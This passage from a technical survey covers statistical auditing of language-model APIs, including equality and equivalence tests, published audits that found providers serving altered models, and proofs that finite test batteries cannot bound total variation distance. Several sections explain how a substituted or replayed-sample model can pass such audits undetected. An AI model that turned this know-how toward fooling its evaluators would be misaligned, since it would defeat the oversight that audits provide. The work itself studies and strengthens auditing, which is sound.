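The relevant notion of size is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best function in the family can match labels that someone assigned to the samples by coin flips. A family that fits coin flips well will also find a "difference" between two batches of responses from the same model. For example, there are $2^{1000}$ yes-no tests on a set of 1,000 possible responses. The sharper calculation above gives about 280,000 samples for an error of 0.05 on all of them, against 3,318 for a battery of 100. (Other methods of estimating TV need fewer, but their requirements also grow with the number of possible responses.)

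Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a family that separates distributions from one that separates them strongly. They prove that a family separates all distributions if weighted sums of its functions can approximate every bounded continuous function. Even single-neuron networks satisfy this condition if the neuron's parameters can vary freely. Yet the resulting distance can be tiny for distributions that are very different by a standard measure, and the ratio between the two distances can be unbounded. Strong separation matters more to an evaluator, because samples can show only that a distance is below a value such as 0.02, never that it is exactly zero. The evaluator then needs to know how large the TV can be when the distance is 0.02.

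### Tests of equality and tests of equivalence

Most audits use a test of equality, which rejects the null hypothesis $P=Q$ if the data would be very surprising under that hypothesis. A rejection is evidence that the models differ. A failure to reject may mean that the models are equal, or that they differ and the sample was too small to show it. The chance of rejecting when the models do differ is called the *power* of the test. A test that compares one response from each model has almost no power, so an auditor who uses it will pass nearly any provider.

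An *equivalence test* swaps the usual null and alternative hypotheses. The evaluator declares a margin in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least that large in either direction. The standard version uses two one-sided tests (TOST), one against a gap above the margin and one against a gap below minus the margin. With a 5% error rate for each, this is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies that the gap is smaller than the margin. Small samples give wide intervals, so an evaluator who collects too little data fails to get the certificate.

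The two tests can give any combination of results. The table uses a margin of 0.05. The equality test rejects when the same interval excludes zero, so its false-alarm rate is 10%.

| 90% interval for the gap | Equality test | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.12 to 0.14 | No difference found | No certificate |
| −0.02 to 0.03 | No difference found | Gap certified below 0.05 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | Difference found | Gap certified below 0.05 |
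| 0.07 to 0.11 | Difference found | No certificate |

The third row occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared the accuracy of 12 models in the two languages. All 12 were equivalent across languages within a margin of ten percentage points. For four of them, an equality test also found a difference, which was at most 4.8 points.

An equivalence test requires someone to choose a margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points to compare eight models on a measure called fidelity deviation. These eight differed from the high-fidelity models by 30 to 48 points, so a difference of five among them would matter little to someone choosing a model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reported the smallest margin at which its equivalence test would succeed. For a gap in pass rates, this is the size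 of the estimated gap plus 1.645 standard errors. We think reporting this margin is better because readers can compare it with the tolerance their own use requires.

Developers who compress models often claim that the compressed version is as good as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims from papers, model cards and vendor documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance. For five, the source reported too little to assess the claim numerically.

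Singh also gives the number of questions that such a claim needs. If both models answer the same questions, the noise in their accuracy gap depends on the fraction $p_d$ of questions that exactly one of them gets right. For an 80% chance of certifying a margin $\mu$ when the true gap is zero, the requirement is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{\mu^2}\approx\frac{6.18\,p_d}{\mu^2}.$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, compressed models and their originals typically disagree in this way on 14% of questions. A two-point margin then requires 2,164 questions, and a one-point margin requires 8,656. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise the requirement for a two-point margin to 7,727. GPQA, a harder benchmark, requires only 749 questions for a two-point margin because the models disagree on a smaller share of them.

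A successful test of this kind certifies one gap, the one in average accuracy. In one of Singh's experiments, two compression methods applied to the same model gave accuracies 0.58 points apart on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They disagreed on which problems they solved in 17.7% of cases. Across 1,707 comparisons from public records, 145 showed identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. If both models always give the same answer to the same question, each such disagreement is a prompt on which their TV is 1. The average TV over the questions is then at least the rate of disagreement, which can be many times the gap in accuracy. (If the models answer at random, part of the disagreement is noise that a model would also show against itself.)

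### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues built the best-known equality test for language models. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that depends on the choice of kernel. A small sample of long answers may contain no identical responses for an exact-match kernel to count. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, and they relate it to the Hamming distance between strings.

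We can work out what this kernel measures. Write $P_i(v)$ for the probability that the token at position $i$ is $v$. Substituting the kernel into the formula for MMD gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_i\sum_v\bigl(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\bigr)^2.$$

So the statistic compares the two models one position at a time and ignores dependence between positions. The earlier pair of distributions on three-bit strings match on each separate bit, so their Hamming MMD is zero even though their TV is 3/4. No number of samples would let this test find the difference. Gao and colleagues note that their distance is only a pseudometric, but argue that the changes providers make in practice tend to show up in it.

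Their simulations mostly support this. Each prompt set had 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model continued for 50 tokens. The evaluator drew about ten responses per prompt, or 250 from each model. The altered models stored their weights at lower precision or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power across these alterations was 77.4%, so a typical altered model would pass more than one audit in five. Power was much lower against fp16, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Gao and colleagues suggest that the kernel doesn't detect how fp16 changes the output, but power would also be low if fp16 changed the output very little.

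The test was good at detecting when a model had been replaced by an entirely different one. Power was 100% for all pairs except some within the Llama family, such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, where it was 75%. The test was less good at detecting very small changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 variants of each of five models, some with as little as one step of further training. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a changed model as more changed than an unchanged one. Model Equality Testing scored 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. Their own method, which uses token probabilities, scored 0.915.

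In their summer 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues accepted both the full-precision and fp16 versions of a model as legitimate. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each test. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity ran four of these, Amazon Bedrock three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. For the 20 endpoints that passed, the test detected no difference from an accepted version at about ten responses per prompt, but it gives no upper bound on how different they might be.

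### Behavioural Shift Auditing

With a large enough sample, a test of exact equality will flag changes that nobody cares about. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A scoring function gives each response a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity, and the audit measures the distance between the two models' score distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the expected value of $\phi(\text{score})$ over a family of small neural networks $\phi$ with outputs between $-q$ and $q$, for some $q$ below one half. It is an integral probability metric, and the bound on $\phi$ makes it smaller than the TV between the models unless both are zero.

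The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, both models respond, their responses get scores $b$ and $b'$, and the auditor multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\phi$ is a network trained only on earlier prompts. If the true distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected value of this factor is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds 1. The wealth then has no tendency to grow, and by a result called Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can check after every prompt and announce a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With the Hoeffding calculation, by contrast, we have to fix the number of samples in advance.

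In the first case study, on toxicity, Richter and colleagues began with $\varepsilon=0$ and tested versions of Llama 3 8B that had lost their safety behaviour through further training. The test flagged even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. They then trained five versions on unrelated tasks, such as translation and describing code, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0038, the distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings. The test flagged all five in every run, and one of them was more toxic than a sixth model that its makers had deliberately "uncensored". The test flagged a version less often as $\varepsilon$ approached that version's true distance from the original.

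In the second, a developer wants to know whether translation quality has changed by more than it would from adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The effect of adding examples set the tolerance at about 0.0072. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with much better translation scores, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

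The null hypothesis is that the distance is *at most* $\varepsilon$, so an alarm proves that the models are further apart than that, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that they are close. Despite the tolerance, this is therefore not an equivalence test. Richter and colleagues describe a regulator who wants to confirm that a deployed model still behaves like the version it certified. That regulator would need the opposite null hypothesis, that the distance is greater than $\varepsilon$, which is harder to reject. An auditor needs only one network $\phi$ on which the models differ to raise an alarm, but would have to bound the difference for every network in the family at once to certify a small distance. Even then, the bound would cover only the chosen score on the chosen stream of prompts. Richter and colleagues also note that the method is not designed to find backdoors, which change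 behaviour only on rare inputs.

### What audits of 2025 and 2026 found

Endpoints have kept changing since the summer of 2024. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour during 2025, sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the first token in the response. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one change per endpoint per year of observation. All but three affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but both declined to give details. For the 19 OpenAI endpoints, the test again failed to reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed.

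*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without token probabilities, which many providers do not return. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, the model's output on these prompts varies between the two tokens, and a minute change in the weights can make it consistently produce one. On 8 of 53 endpoints, the observed TV on these prompts rose above 0.5 and stayed there for at least four days during 23 days of monitoring. In one case, the provider's changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Because the prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, a TV of 0.5 on them is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary user would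 notice.

The resale market looks worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow" services used in 187 academic papers. These services claim to pass requests on to official models, but an audit of three of them found widespread differences in behaviour from the official services. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a cheap check for such resellers in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The auditor sends a total of 250 requests, repeating five questions that each have a short list of possible answers, such as picking a number or a colour. With so few possible answers, the auditor can compare the whole output distribution on each question, which is infeasible for long text. In trials with 16 models, the check usually caught a full replacement for under five cents, but it also raised alarms when the model was correct and only its settings had changed.

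That problem affects every test of exact equality, because honest providers differ in their settings. *API-TAIL* deals with it by setting its alarm threshold high enough to pass a pool of legitimate configurations. With thresholds set the same way, Model Equality Testing and a later method, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had zero power at 200 requests against a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. An honest provider with an unusual temperature can be further from the claimed model than this cheating provider is, so a test that measures only distance cannot pass the honest one and flag the cheating one.

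*API-TAIL* instead adjusts for temperature and then counts individual responses that remain very improbable under the claimed model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints in the trial. Against the main substitute in each of four settings, its power at 10% substitution ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. In that case its power was zero at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. At 25% substitution and 200 requests, its power was 0.07, so a provider that sent a quarter of its traffic to the older model would pass 93% of the time.

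A rejection is limited in scope too. Wu and colleagues sort responses into a few categories before comparing them with a trusted reference. The divergence between the category distributions can't exceed the divergence between full responses, just as a battery distance can't exceed TV. They state that a rejection shows inconsistency only for the prompts, categories, settings and time window of the audit. A rejection also provides little information about quality. Across seven routes to hosted models, their average measure of deviation had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

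## Why a finite battery gives no bound for arbitrary distributions

Suppose an evaluator knows every pass rate in a battery exactly, and the two models have the same pass rates. If the models' output distributions are unrestricted, the total variation distance (TV) between them can still be close to 1. The argument has four premises.

1. The battery is a finite list of $m$ tests, and the evaluator compares the models only through their pass rates.
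2. There are many more possible responses than tests.
3. The reference model $P$ spreads its probability widely. Even its likeliest response has only a small probability, $p_{\max}$.
4. The other model may have any output distribution.

It follows that some distribution $Q$ has exactly the same $m$ pass rates as $P$, and yet

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\ge\;1-(m+1)\,p_{\max}.$$

More samples don't help, because they only improve the estimates of pass rates that are already equal.

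### Counting dimensions

Take a single prompt with $N$ possible responses. To change a distribution without changing any pass rate, we add a number $h(y)$ to the probability of each response $y$, where some of these numbers are negative and

$$\sum_y h(y)=0,\qquad \sum_y h(y)\,t_i(y)=0\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

These are $m+1$ linear equations in $N$ unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least $N-m-1$ dimensions. Bělík, Chan and Narayan (2025), in *Efficient and Robust Carathéodory-Steinitz Pruning of Positive Discrete Measures*, make the same count for numerical integration, where the functions to be integrated correspond to the tests. For a 250-token answer, $N$ is about $10^{1277}$, and a battery of 1,000 tests fixes at most 1,001 of those dimensions.

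If there are at least $m+2$ responses, the equations have a nonzero solution $h$. Its positive and negative parts have equal totals because $h$ adds up to 0. Dividing each part by that total gives two distributions with identical pass rates and no response in common, so their TV is 1. When the model class contains every distribution, the best bound the battery can give is therefore $\varepsilon(0)=1$, which is trivial because TV never exceeds 1. Geometers know this splitting argument as Radon's theorem. The medical example, with three responses and one test, was the smallest case.

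A politeness test gives the responses A, B, C and D the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The entries of $h=(2,-3,1,0)$ sum to zero, and so do their products with these values. A model that gives A two thirds of the time and C one third therefore has the same pass rate, 0.2, as a model that always gives B.

This pair of models is the worst case over both $P$ and $Q$, but an evaluator usually knows one of the models. For some reference models $P$, any $Q$ that matches $P$'s pass rates must equal $P$. Suppose $P$ always gives the same response and one of the tests passes only that response. Any $Q$ with a pass rate of 1 on that test must also always give that response, however many others are possible. A different $Q$ with the same pass rate would have to lower the probability of some other response, which is already zero under $P$. The argument therefore needs a premise about how widely $P$ spreads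 its probability.

### Carathéodory's construction

Each response $y$ corresponds to a point in $m$-dimensional space with coordinates $t_1(y),\dots,t_m(y)$. The pass rates of $P$ are the average of these points, weighted by $P$'s probabilities. Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911 that any weighted average of points in $m$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $m+1$ of them. The new weights define a distribution $Q$ on at most $m+1$ responses with the same pass rates as $P$.

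Bělík and colleagues describe a procedure for finding $Q$, which they trace to Ernst Steinitz. It starts with $P$. As long as more than $m+1$ responses have positive probability, the equations have a non-zero solution $h$ on those responses alone. The procedure subtracts a growing multiple of $h$ until one of the probabilities reaches zero, then drops that response. The remaining probabilities are still non-negative and add up to 1, and every pass rate is unchanged. Each round removes at least one response.

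With the politeness test and a uniform $P$, this takes two rounds:

| Response | Test value | P | After one round | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Pass rate** | | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

To get the bound on TV, let $S$ be the set of responses with nonzero probability under $Q$. A test that passes only the responses outside $S$ has a pass rate of $1-P(S)$ under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, so the TV is at least $1-P(S)$. Since $S$ contains at most $m+1$ responses, $P(S)$ is at most $(m+1)p_{\max}$, and the TV is therefore at least $1-(m+1)p_{\max}$. For the distributions in the table, this bound is $1-2(0.25)=0.5$, which equals the TV between $P$ and $Q$.

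For a battery of 1,000 tests and a model with no response more probable than one in a million, the bound is $1-0.001001$, or about 0.999. Doubling the battery lowers the bound only to 0.998, and lowering it to one half would take about 500,000 tests.

Any particular long answer usually has a probability far below one in a million. If the model never gives any token a probability above 0.9, no 250-token response has a probability above $0.9^{250}$, which is about $3.6\times10^{-12}$. For short answers the bound can be uninformative. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B" 90% of the time, the right-hand side is negative, but the evaluator can measure the probability of each option instead.

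When the tests use different prompts, each prompt has its own small set of equations, and $Q$ needs even fewer responses per prompt. On a benchmark of 500 questions with one yes-no test each, $Q$ can assign all its probability for each question to one passing response and one failing response, with the same pass rate as $P$. It then matches $P$'s pass rate on every question, and therefore its average score, but its TV from $P$ is at least $1-2p_{\max}$ on every question.

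Among the many distributions $Q$ with the same pass rates as $P$, linear programming can find one that makes a chosen untested behaviour as common as possible, and a solution again exists on at most $m+1$ responses. In the politeness example, suppose D, which $P$ gives 25% of the time, is polite but dangerous. A model with the same pass rate might never give D, or might give it 45% of the time and A the other 55%.

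Such calculations are practical when someone can list the responses. Bělík and colleagues ran their version of the pruning procedure on a billion points, using memory that depends only on the number of functions. The theorem doesn't need a finite list. An appendix to *Universal bound on the cardinality of local hidden variables in networks* (2017), a paper on quantum physics, proves it for any probability distribution on a bounded set of points, so removing the limit on response length would not help the evaluator.

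### Keeping the joint verdicts

An even simpler construction works if the evaluator instead keeps the full row of $m$ yes-no verdicts for each response. We form $Q$ by grouping responses with the same row, keeping one response from each group, and giving it the group's total probability under $P$. Each row then has the same probability under $Q$ as under $P$, so the joint-verdict distance is 0. If $K$ different rows occur, the TV distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at least $1-Kp_{\max}$.

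Ten yes-no tests have at most 1,024 possible rows, so with $p_{\max}$ at one in a million the TV is again about 0.999. With 20 tests, the bound may be uninformative, depending on how many rows the tests actually produce. If the tests tend to pass and fail together and only 5,000 rows occur, the TV is still at least 0.995. But if almost every response has its own row, the rows identify the responses, and the evaluator is estimating $P$ itself, with all the sampling problems that brings.

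We can keep any response from each group, however untypical. It could be the most harmful response that still gets those ten verdicts.

### The parity example

So far the battery has been small compared with the number of possible responses. Even an enormous battery can fail to detect a TV of 1. Let the responses be strings of $L$ bits, with $P$ uniform on the strings that have an even number of 1s and $Q$ uniform on those that have an odd number.

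Once any $L-1$ bits are fixed, one value of the remaining bit makes the number of 1s even and the other makes it odd. Each setting of those $L-1$ bits therefore has probability $2^{-(L-1)}$ under both $P$ and $Q$, so every test that reads fewer than $L$ bits has the same pass rate under both. But no string has positive probability under both, so their TV distance is 1. A test that reads all $L$ bits and passes strings with an even number of 1s has a pass rate of 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$.

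Cryptographers use this effect to share a secret bit among $L$ people. Each person gets one bit of a random string whose parity is the secret. All $L$ people together can recover the secret, but any $L-1$ of them learn nothing about it. *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets* (Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues, 2016) calls two distributions *$k$-wise indistinguishable* if they agree on every set of $k$ positions. When the order of the bits doesn't matter, agreement on $k$ positions limits how much two distributions can differ on somewhat larger sets. *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (2026) uses the parity pair to show that these limits cannot extend to the whole string.

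For $L=20$ there are more than $10^{157{,}000}$ yes-no tests that read fewer than 20 bits, and a battery containing all of them would still find no difference between $P$ and $Q$. These tests fix every dimension except one. The only changes $h$ they miss are multiples of the function that is $+1$ on even strings and $-1$ on odd ones, and $Q-P$ is one of those multiples. So a large number of tests, even independent ones, does not by itself bound the distance between two distributions, because the bound also depends on which direction the tests miss.

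Bit strings are artificial responses, but similar cases can occur in text. Two models might each write 20 ledger entries, with the pence in each entry uniformly random. One model's entries always add up to a whole number of pounds, and the other's always add up to a penny over. Any 19 entries have the same distribution under both models, so a grader that checks up to 19 entries at a time would never find the difference, while one that adds up all 20 would find it from a single response.

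### A random sample, stored and replayed

One might object that all these distributions are contrived. Building $Q$ from Carathéodory's theorem requires knowing the battery and choosing the responses to suit it, and nobody develops a model that way.

But $Q$ doesn't have to be designed around the tests. Draw $n$ responses from $P$ at random, store them, and let $Q$ replay a randomly chosen entry each time. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with 95% probability this $Q$ matches $P$ to within $\varepsilon$ on all $m$ tests as soon as

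$$n\ge\frac{\ln(40m)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 tests and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 53,000 responses. Storing them requires knowing how many tests there are, but not what they check. If no response has probability above one in a million under $P$, the TV between $P$ and the stored list is at least 0.947. For the 250-token answers considered above, it is at least 0.999999.

The list has to be longer than Carathéodory's 1,001 responses, and the match is only approximate. But the list will probably also pass any other battery of the same size that someone writes without seeing it.

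Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove a stronger result, in which the evaluator may look. They consider all tests that a discriminator network of a given design with $p$ adjustable parameters can compute. For such tests, their result says that a stored sample passes every network in the family at once, to within $\varepsilon$, if

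$$n\ge\frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $L$ bounds how fast the network's output changes with its parameters. Apart from the logarithm, this is about $p/\varepsilon^2$ entries. The sample lacks this property with probability at most $e^{-p}$.

The proof replaces the infinite family with a finite grid of networks, chosen so that every network in the family behaves almost like one on the grid. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly proportional to $p$. For any single network, the average over the stored sample is very likely to be close to the true average. The union bound extends this to the whole grid, and it extends to the other networks in the family because each behaves almost like one on the grid.

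The result covers all the networks simultaneously, so an evaluator could read the stored list, train the best possible discriminator against it, and still fail. The list is too long for a network with $p$ parameters to exploit. Arora and colleagues add that giving the discriminator more samples from $P$ doesn't help, since it is limited by its capacity. For a discriminator with a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^8$. Even if the constant and the logarithm made the list a hundred times longer, its TV distance from our 250-token model would be above 0.96.

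A small distance over a restricted family of tests can therefore mean either that the distributions are close or that the tests are too weak to distinguish them (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

A stored list repeats itself, so an evaluator who looks for repeats can detect this $Q$. With 53,000 entries, there is about an even chance of a repeat within 271 draws, whereas a model with no response likelier than one in a million would produce a repeat in fewer than 4% of samples of that size. But checking for repeats requires comparing responses, and the argument assumes the evaluator has only the pass rates of single-response tests. The check also gets harder as the list grows. A list of a billion long answers takes up about a terabyte, needs about 37,000 draws for an even chance of a repeat, and still has a TV distance of at least 0.996 from the original.

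### Compressed models with the same score and different answers

Developers ship compressed models, which often keep the original model's benchmark score while many individual answers change. This makes them a more realistic example than a stored list, which nobody ships as an ordinary model update.

A benchmark's average score is a single test, so two models can match on it and still differ widely. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much they can differ on individual questions. Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the original model and the compressed one get it right. The four shares add up to 1, and the two accuracies give two more equations, so one dimension stays free. If both models have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from $\max(0,2\alpha-1)$ to $\alpha$. At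 60% accuracy, that range is 20% to 60%, and at the low end exactly one of the models is right on 80% of the questions.

High scores limit how often two models can differ in correctness. If both score 95%, they can differ on at most 10% of the questions. But their answers can still differ in other ways, and two correct answers may have no sentence in common.

In practice the changes are well short of the worst case but still substantial. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called them *flips* in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared six ways of storing a model at lower precision on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the gentlest method caused almost no flips. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps of reasoning, two methods flipped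 between 12% and 30% of answers.

The flips cancel surprisingly well, given that a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the models being more confident when they are right. When Llama 2 70B answered MMLU questions correctly, its first choice was more probable than its second by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more often. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

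Suppose the original got 600 of 1,000 questions right. Then 30 right answers would become wrong and 53 wrong answers would change. If slightly more than a third of those 53, about 20, became right, the score would drop by about one percentage point, although 83 answers had changed.

Among the published comparisons Singh collected in which the two scores were identical, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Equal numbers can easily arise by luck on so few questions, and this case involved an early compressed version of a small model, so the median is more representative.

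Compression has improved since then, but about the same proportion of the change still doesn't show up in the score. Among volunteer-made versions of 2023-era models, the median comparison showed changed results on 13.7% of questions and a 2.6-point change in score. Among later releases from a single vendor, the figures were 4.8% and 0.9 points. In both groups, the share of changed questions was about five times the change in score. Singh warns that neither group is a representative sample of compressed models.

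Some changed answers may have nothing to do with compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compresses a small model that chooses among fixed options. It also reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and orderings to measure how many choices change without compression. A flip rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Felicio (2026) measured how flips relate to TV in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, comparing 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies on the same preceding text at every position. The share of positions at which the most likely next token changed was close to the average TV between the next-token distributions. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. (In a later test on computer code, the ratio fell below 1 for two models.) So if answers consist of a single token and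 7% of them change, a reasonable estimate of the average TV is 0.07. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports TV from the original model alongside accuracy and flips when it compares compression methods with similar benchmark scores.

These cases are weaker than the constructions in two ways. An evaluator who compared the models question by question would notice the flips that averaging hides. The average TV on single tokens is also only 0.07, while the theory allows 0.999 for long answers. The cases still show that ordinary engineering can change a model in ways that a benchmark score misses, even when nobody intends to pass the benchmark.

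### The premise that can be denied

For open-ended text, an evaluator has to accept most of the argument's premises. Every battery is finite, possible responses vastly outnumber tests, and at ordinary sampling settings a model spreads its probability thinly over many long answers. The evaluator can, however, reject the assumption that the other model could have any output distribution.

How plausible it is that a model serves stored answers depends on who supplies it. A provider that wants to pass an audit cheaply could do this, at least for prompts it recognises. It is not a serious possibility for a compressed copy of a known model, because the copy computes its answers with a network of the same design and similar weights. The measured differences between the copy and the original are also usually moderate.

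A similar problem in signal processing shows how much such knowledge can reduce the number of measurements needed. Recovering an arbitrary list of $d$ numbers requires at least $d$ linear measurements. If at most $k$ of the numbers are nonzero, Zhao's review shows that about $k\log(d/k)$ random measurements are enough, up to a constant factor. With $d$ at a million and $k$ at 100, that is on the order of 1,000 measurements instead of a million. Pass rates are also linear measurements, so a small enough model class could in principle reduce the number of tests a battery needs in the same way. But benchmark questions are not random measurements, and Zhao also notes that when the assumed structure is false, the reconstruction is wrong even though it fits every measurement.

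The battery can't show whether a model belongs to a smaller class, because whatever pass rates an evaluator observes, some distribution on $m+1$ stored responses has exactly the same ones. Evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as access to the model's weights or knowledge of how its developer built it.

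## Complete test suites for machines with a bounded number of states

If an evaluator knows that a deterministic machine has at most a certain number of internal states, a finite battery can prove that it behaves correctly on every possible input. This oldest positive answer to our question goes back to papers on sequential circuits by Moore in 1956 and Hennie in 1964. Engineers now use the same methods to test network protocols and control software.

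### Finite state machines and k-complete suites

A *finite state machine* reads inputs one at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the next input together determine the output and the next state. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the example of a turnstile, which has two states and two inputs:

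| State | Coin | Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locked | No response, becomes unlocked | "Locked", stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response, stays unlocked | "Free", becomes locked |

The state holds everything about the past that can still affect the future. For example, the state of an unlocked turnstile does not record whether someone put in one coin or five. For a chatbot, the inputs could be the user's messages, and the state would be whatever in the earlier conversation can still affect its replies.

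In this field, a test is a sequence of inputs given to a machine in its starting state. The machine passes if its outputs match those of a known reference machine, the *specification*. In our terms, the input sequence is the prompt, and the test passes only the specification's response. Since the machines are deterministic, every pass rate is 0 or 1, as is the total variation distance (TV) on each prompt.

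In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) call a finite test suite *k-complete* for a specification if every machine with at most $k$ states that passes it gives the same outputs as the specification on all input sequences. For these machines, passing the suite certifies a worst-prompt TV of 0 over infinitely many prompts. The suite must distinguish the specification from every machine in the class that behaves differently, but it need not be separating for the whole class, because two different faulty machines may fail exactly the same tests.

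Without the bound $k$, no finite suite can do this. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine can behave correctly for $N$ inputs and differently afterwards. Such a machine needs extra states to keep count, and *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) shows how many are enough. Let the specification have $n$ states, and let $\ell$ be the length of the shortest test that is not the beginning of a longer one. Then some faulty machine with $(\ell+1)n$ states passes the suite. In the paper's example, the specification has two states, and the tests 0000 and 100 catch every faulty machine with two states. The formula gives a faulty machine with $(3+1)\times 2=8$ states that passes both tests. Four of these states can never be reached, so a faulty machine with four states also passes.

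### The W-method

Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a general way to build complete suites, now known as the *W-method*. Let $e$ be the number of extra states the tester allows for, so that $k=n+e$. Each test has three parts:

1. **Reach a state.** Choose an input sequence that leads to each state of the specification. For the turnstile, the empty sequence reaches "locked" and one coin reaches "unlocked".
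2. **Try continuations.** Follow it with every possible sequence of up to $e+1$ inputs.
3. **Tell states apart.** Finish with inputs whose outputs identify the state. For the turnstile, one push is enough.

With $e=0$, the continuations are nothing, a coin or a push. Some of the resulting sequences are the beginnings of others, and we can drop them because the longer test covers them. Three tests remain:

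| Test | Expected outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Push, push | "Locked", "locked" |
| Coin, coin, push | None, none, "free" |
| Coin, push, push | None, "free", "locked" |

Suppose a machine with at most two states passes all three tests. A push gives "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the machine is in a different state after the coin, and these two states are the only ones it has. The first test shows that a push at the start leaves the state unchanged, because the second push also gives "locked". The second test shows that another coin leaves the machine unlocked, and the third shows that a push in the unlocked state locks it again. We know the output and the next state for both inputs in both states, so the machine is the turnstile in the table.

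This suite can miss a fault that involves a third state. For example, a turnstile might jam permanently if the first person pushes before paying. It would pass all three tests but fail on "push, coin, push", where it would output "locked" instead of "free". The W-method includes that test once $e=1$, which brings the suite to six tests.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) splits the general proof into two steps. The proof assumes that no two states of the specification behave alike. In the first step, the sequences from part 1 must lead the implementation to at least $n$ different states, because the inputs from part 3 give different outputs in those states. If some states are unreached, one more input must reach at least one of them. At most $e$ states are missing, so $e$ further inputs reach them all.

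In the second step, we use the one remaining input of the continuation to test every transition out of every state, and the inputs from part 3 to identify the state it leads to. Each state of the implementation then corresponds to one state of the specification, and each transition gives the right output and leads to the right corresponding state. The two machines therefore agree on any input sequence, since we can follow it one transition at a time.

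### The cost of extra states

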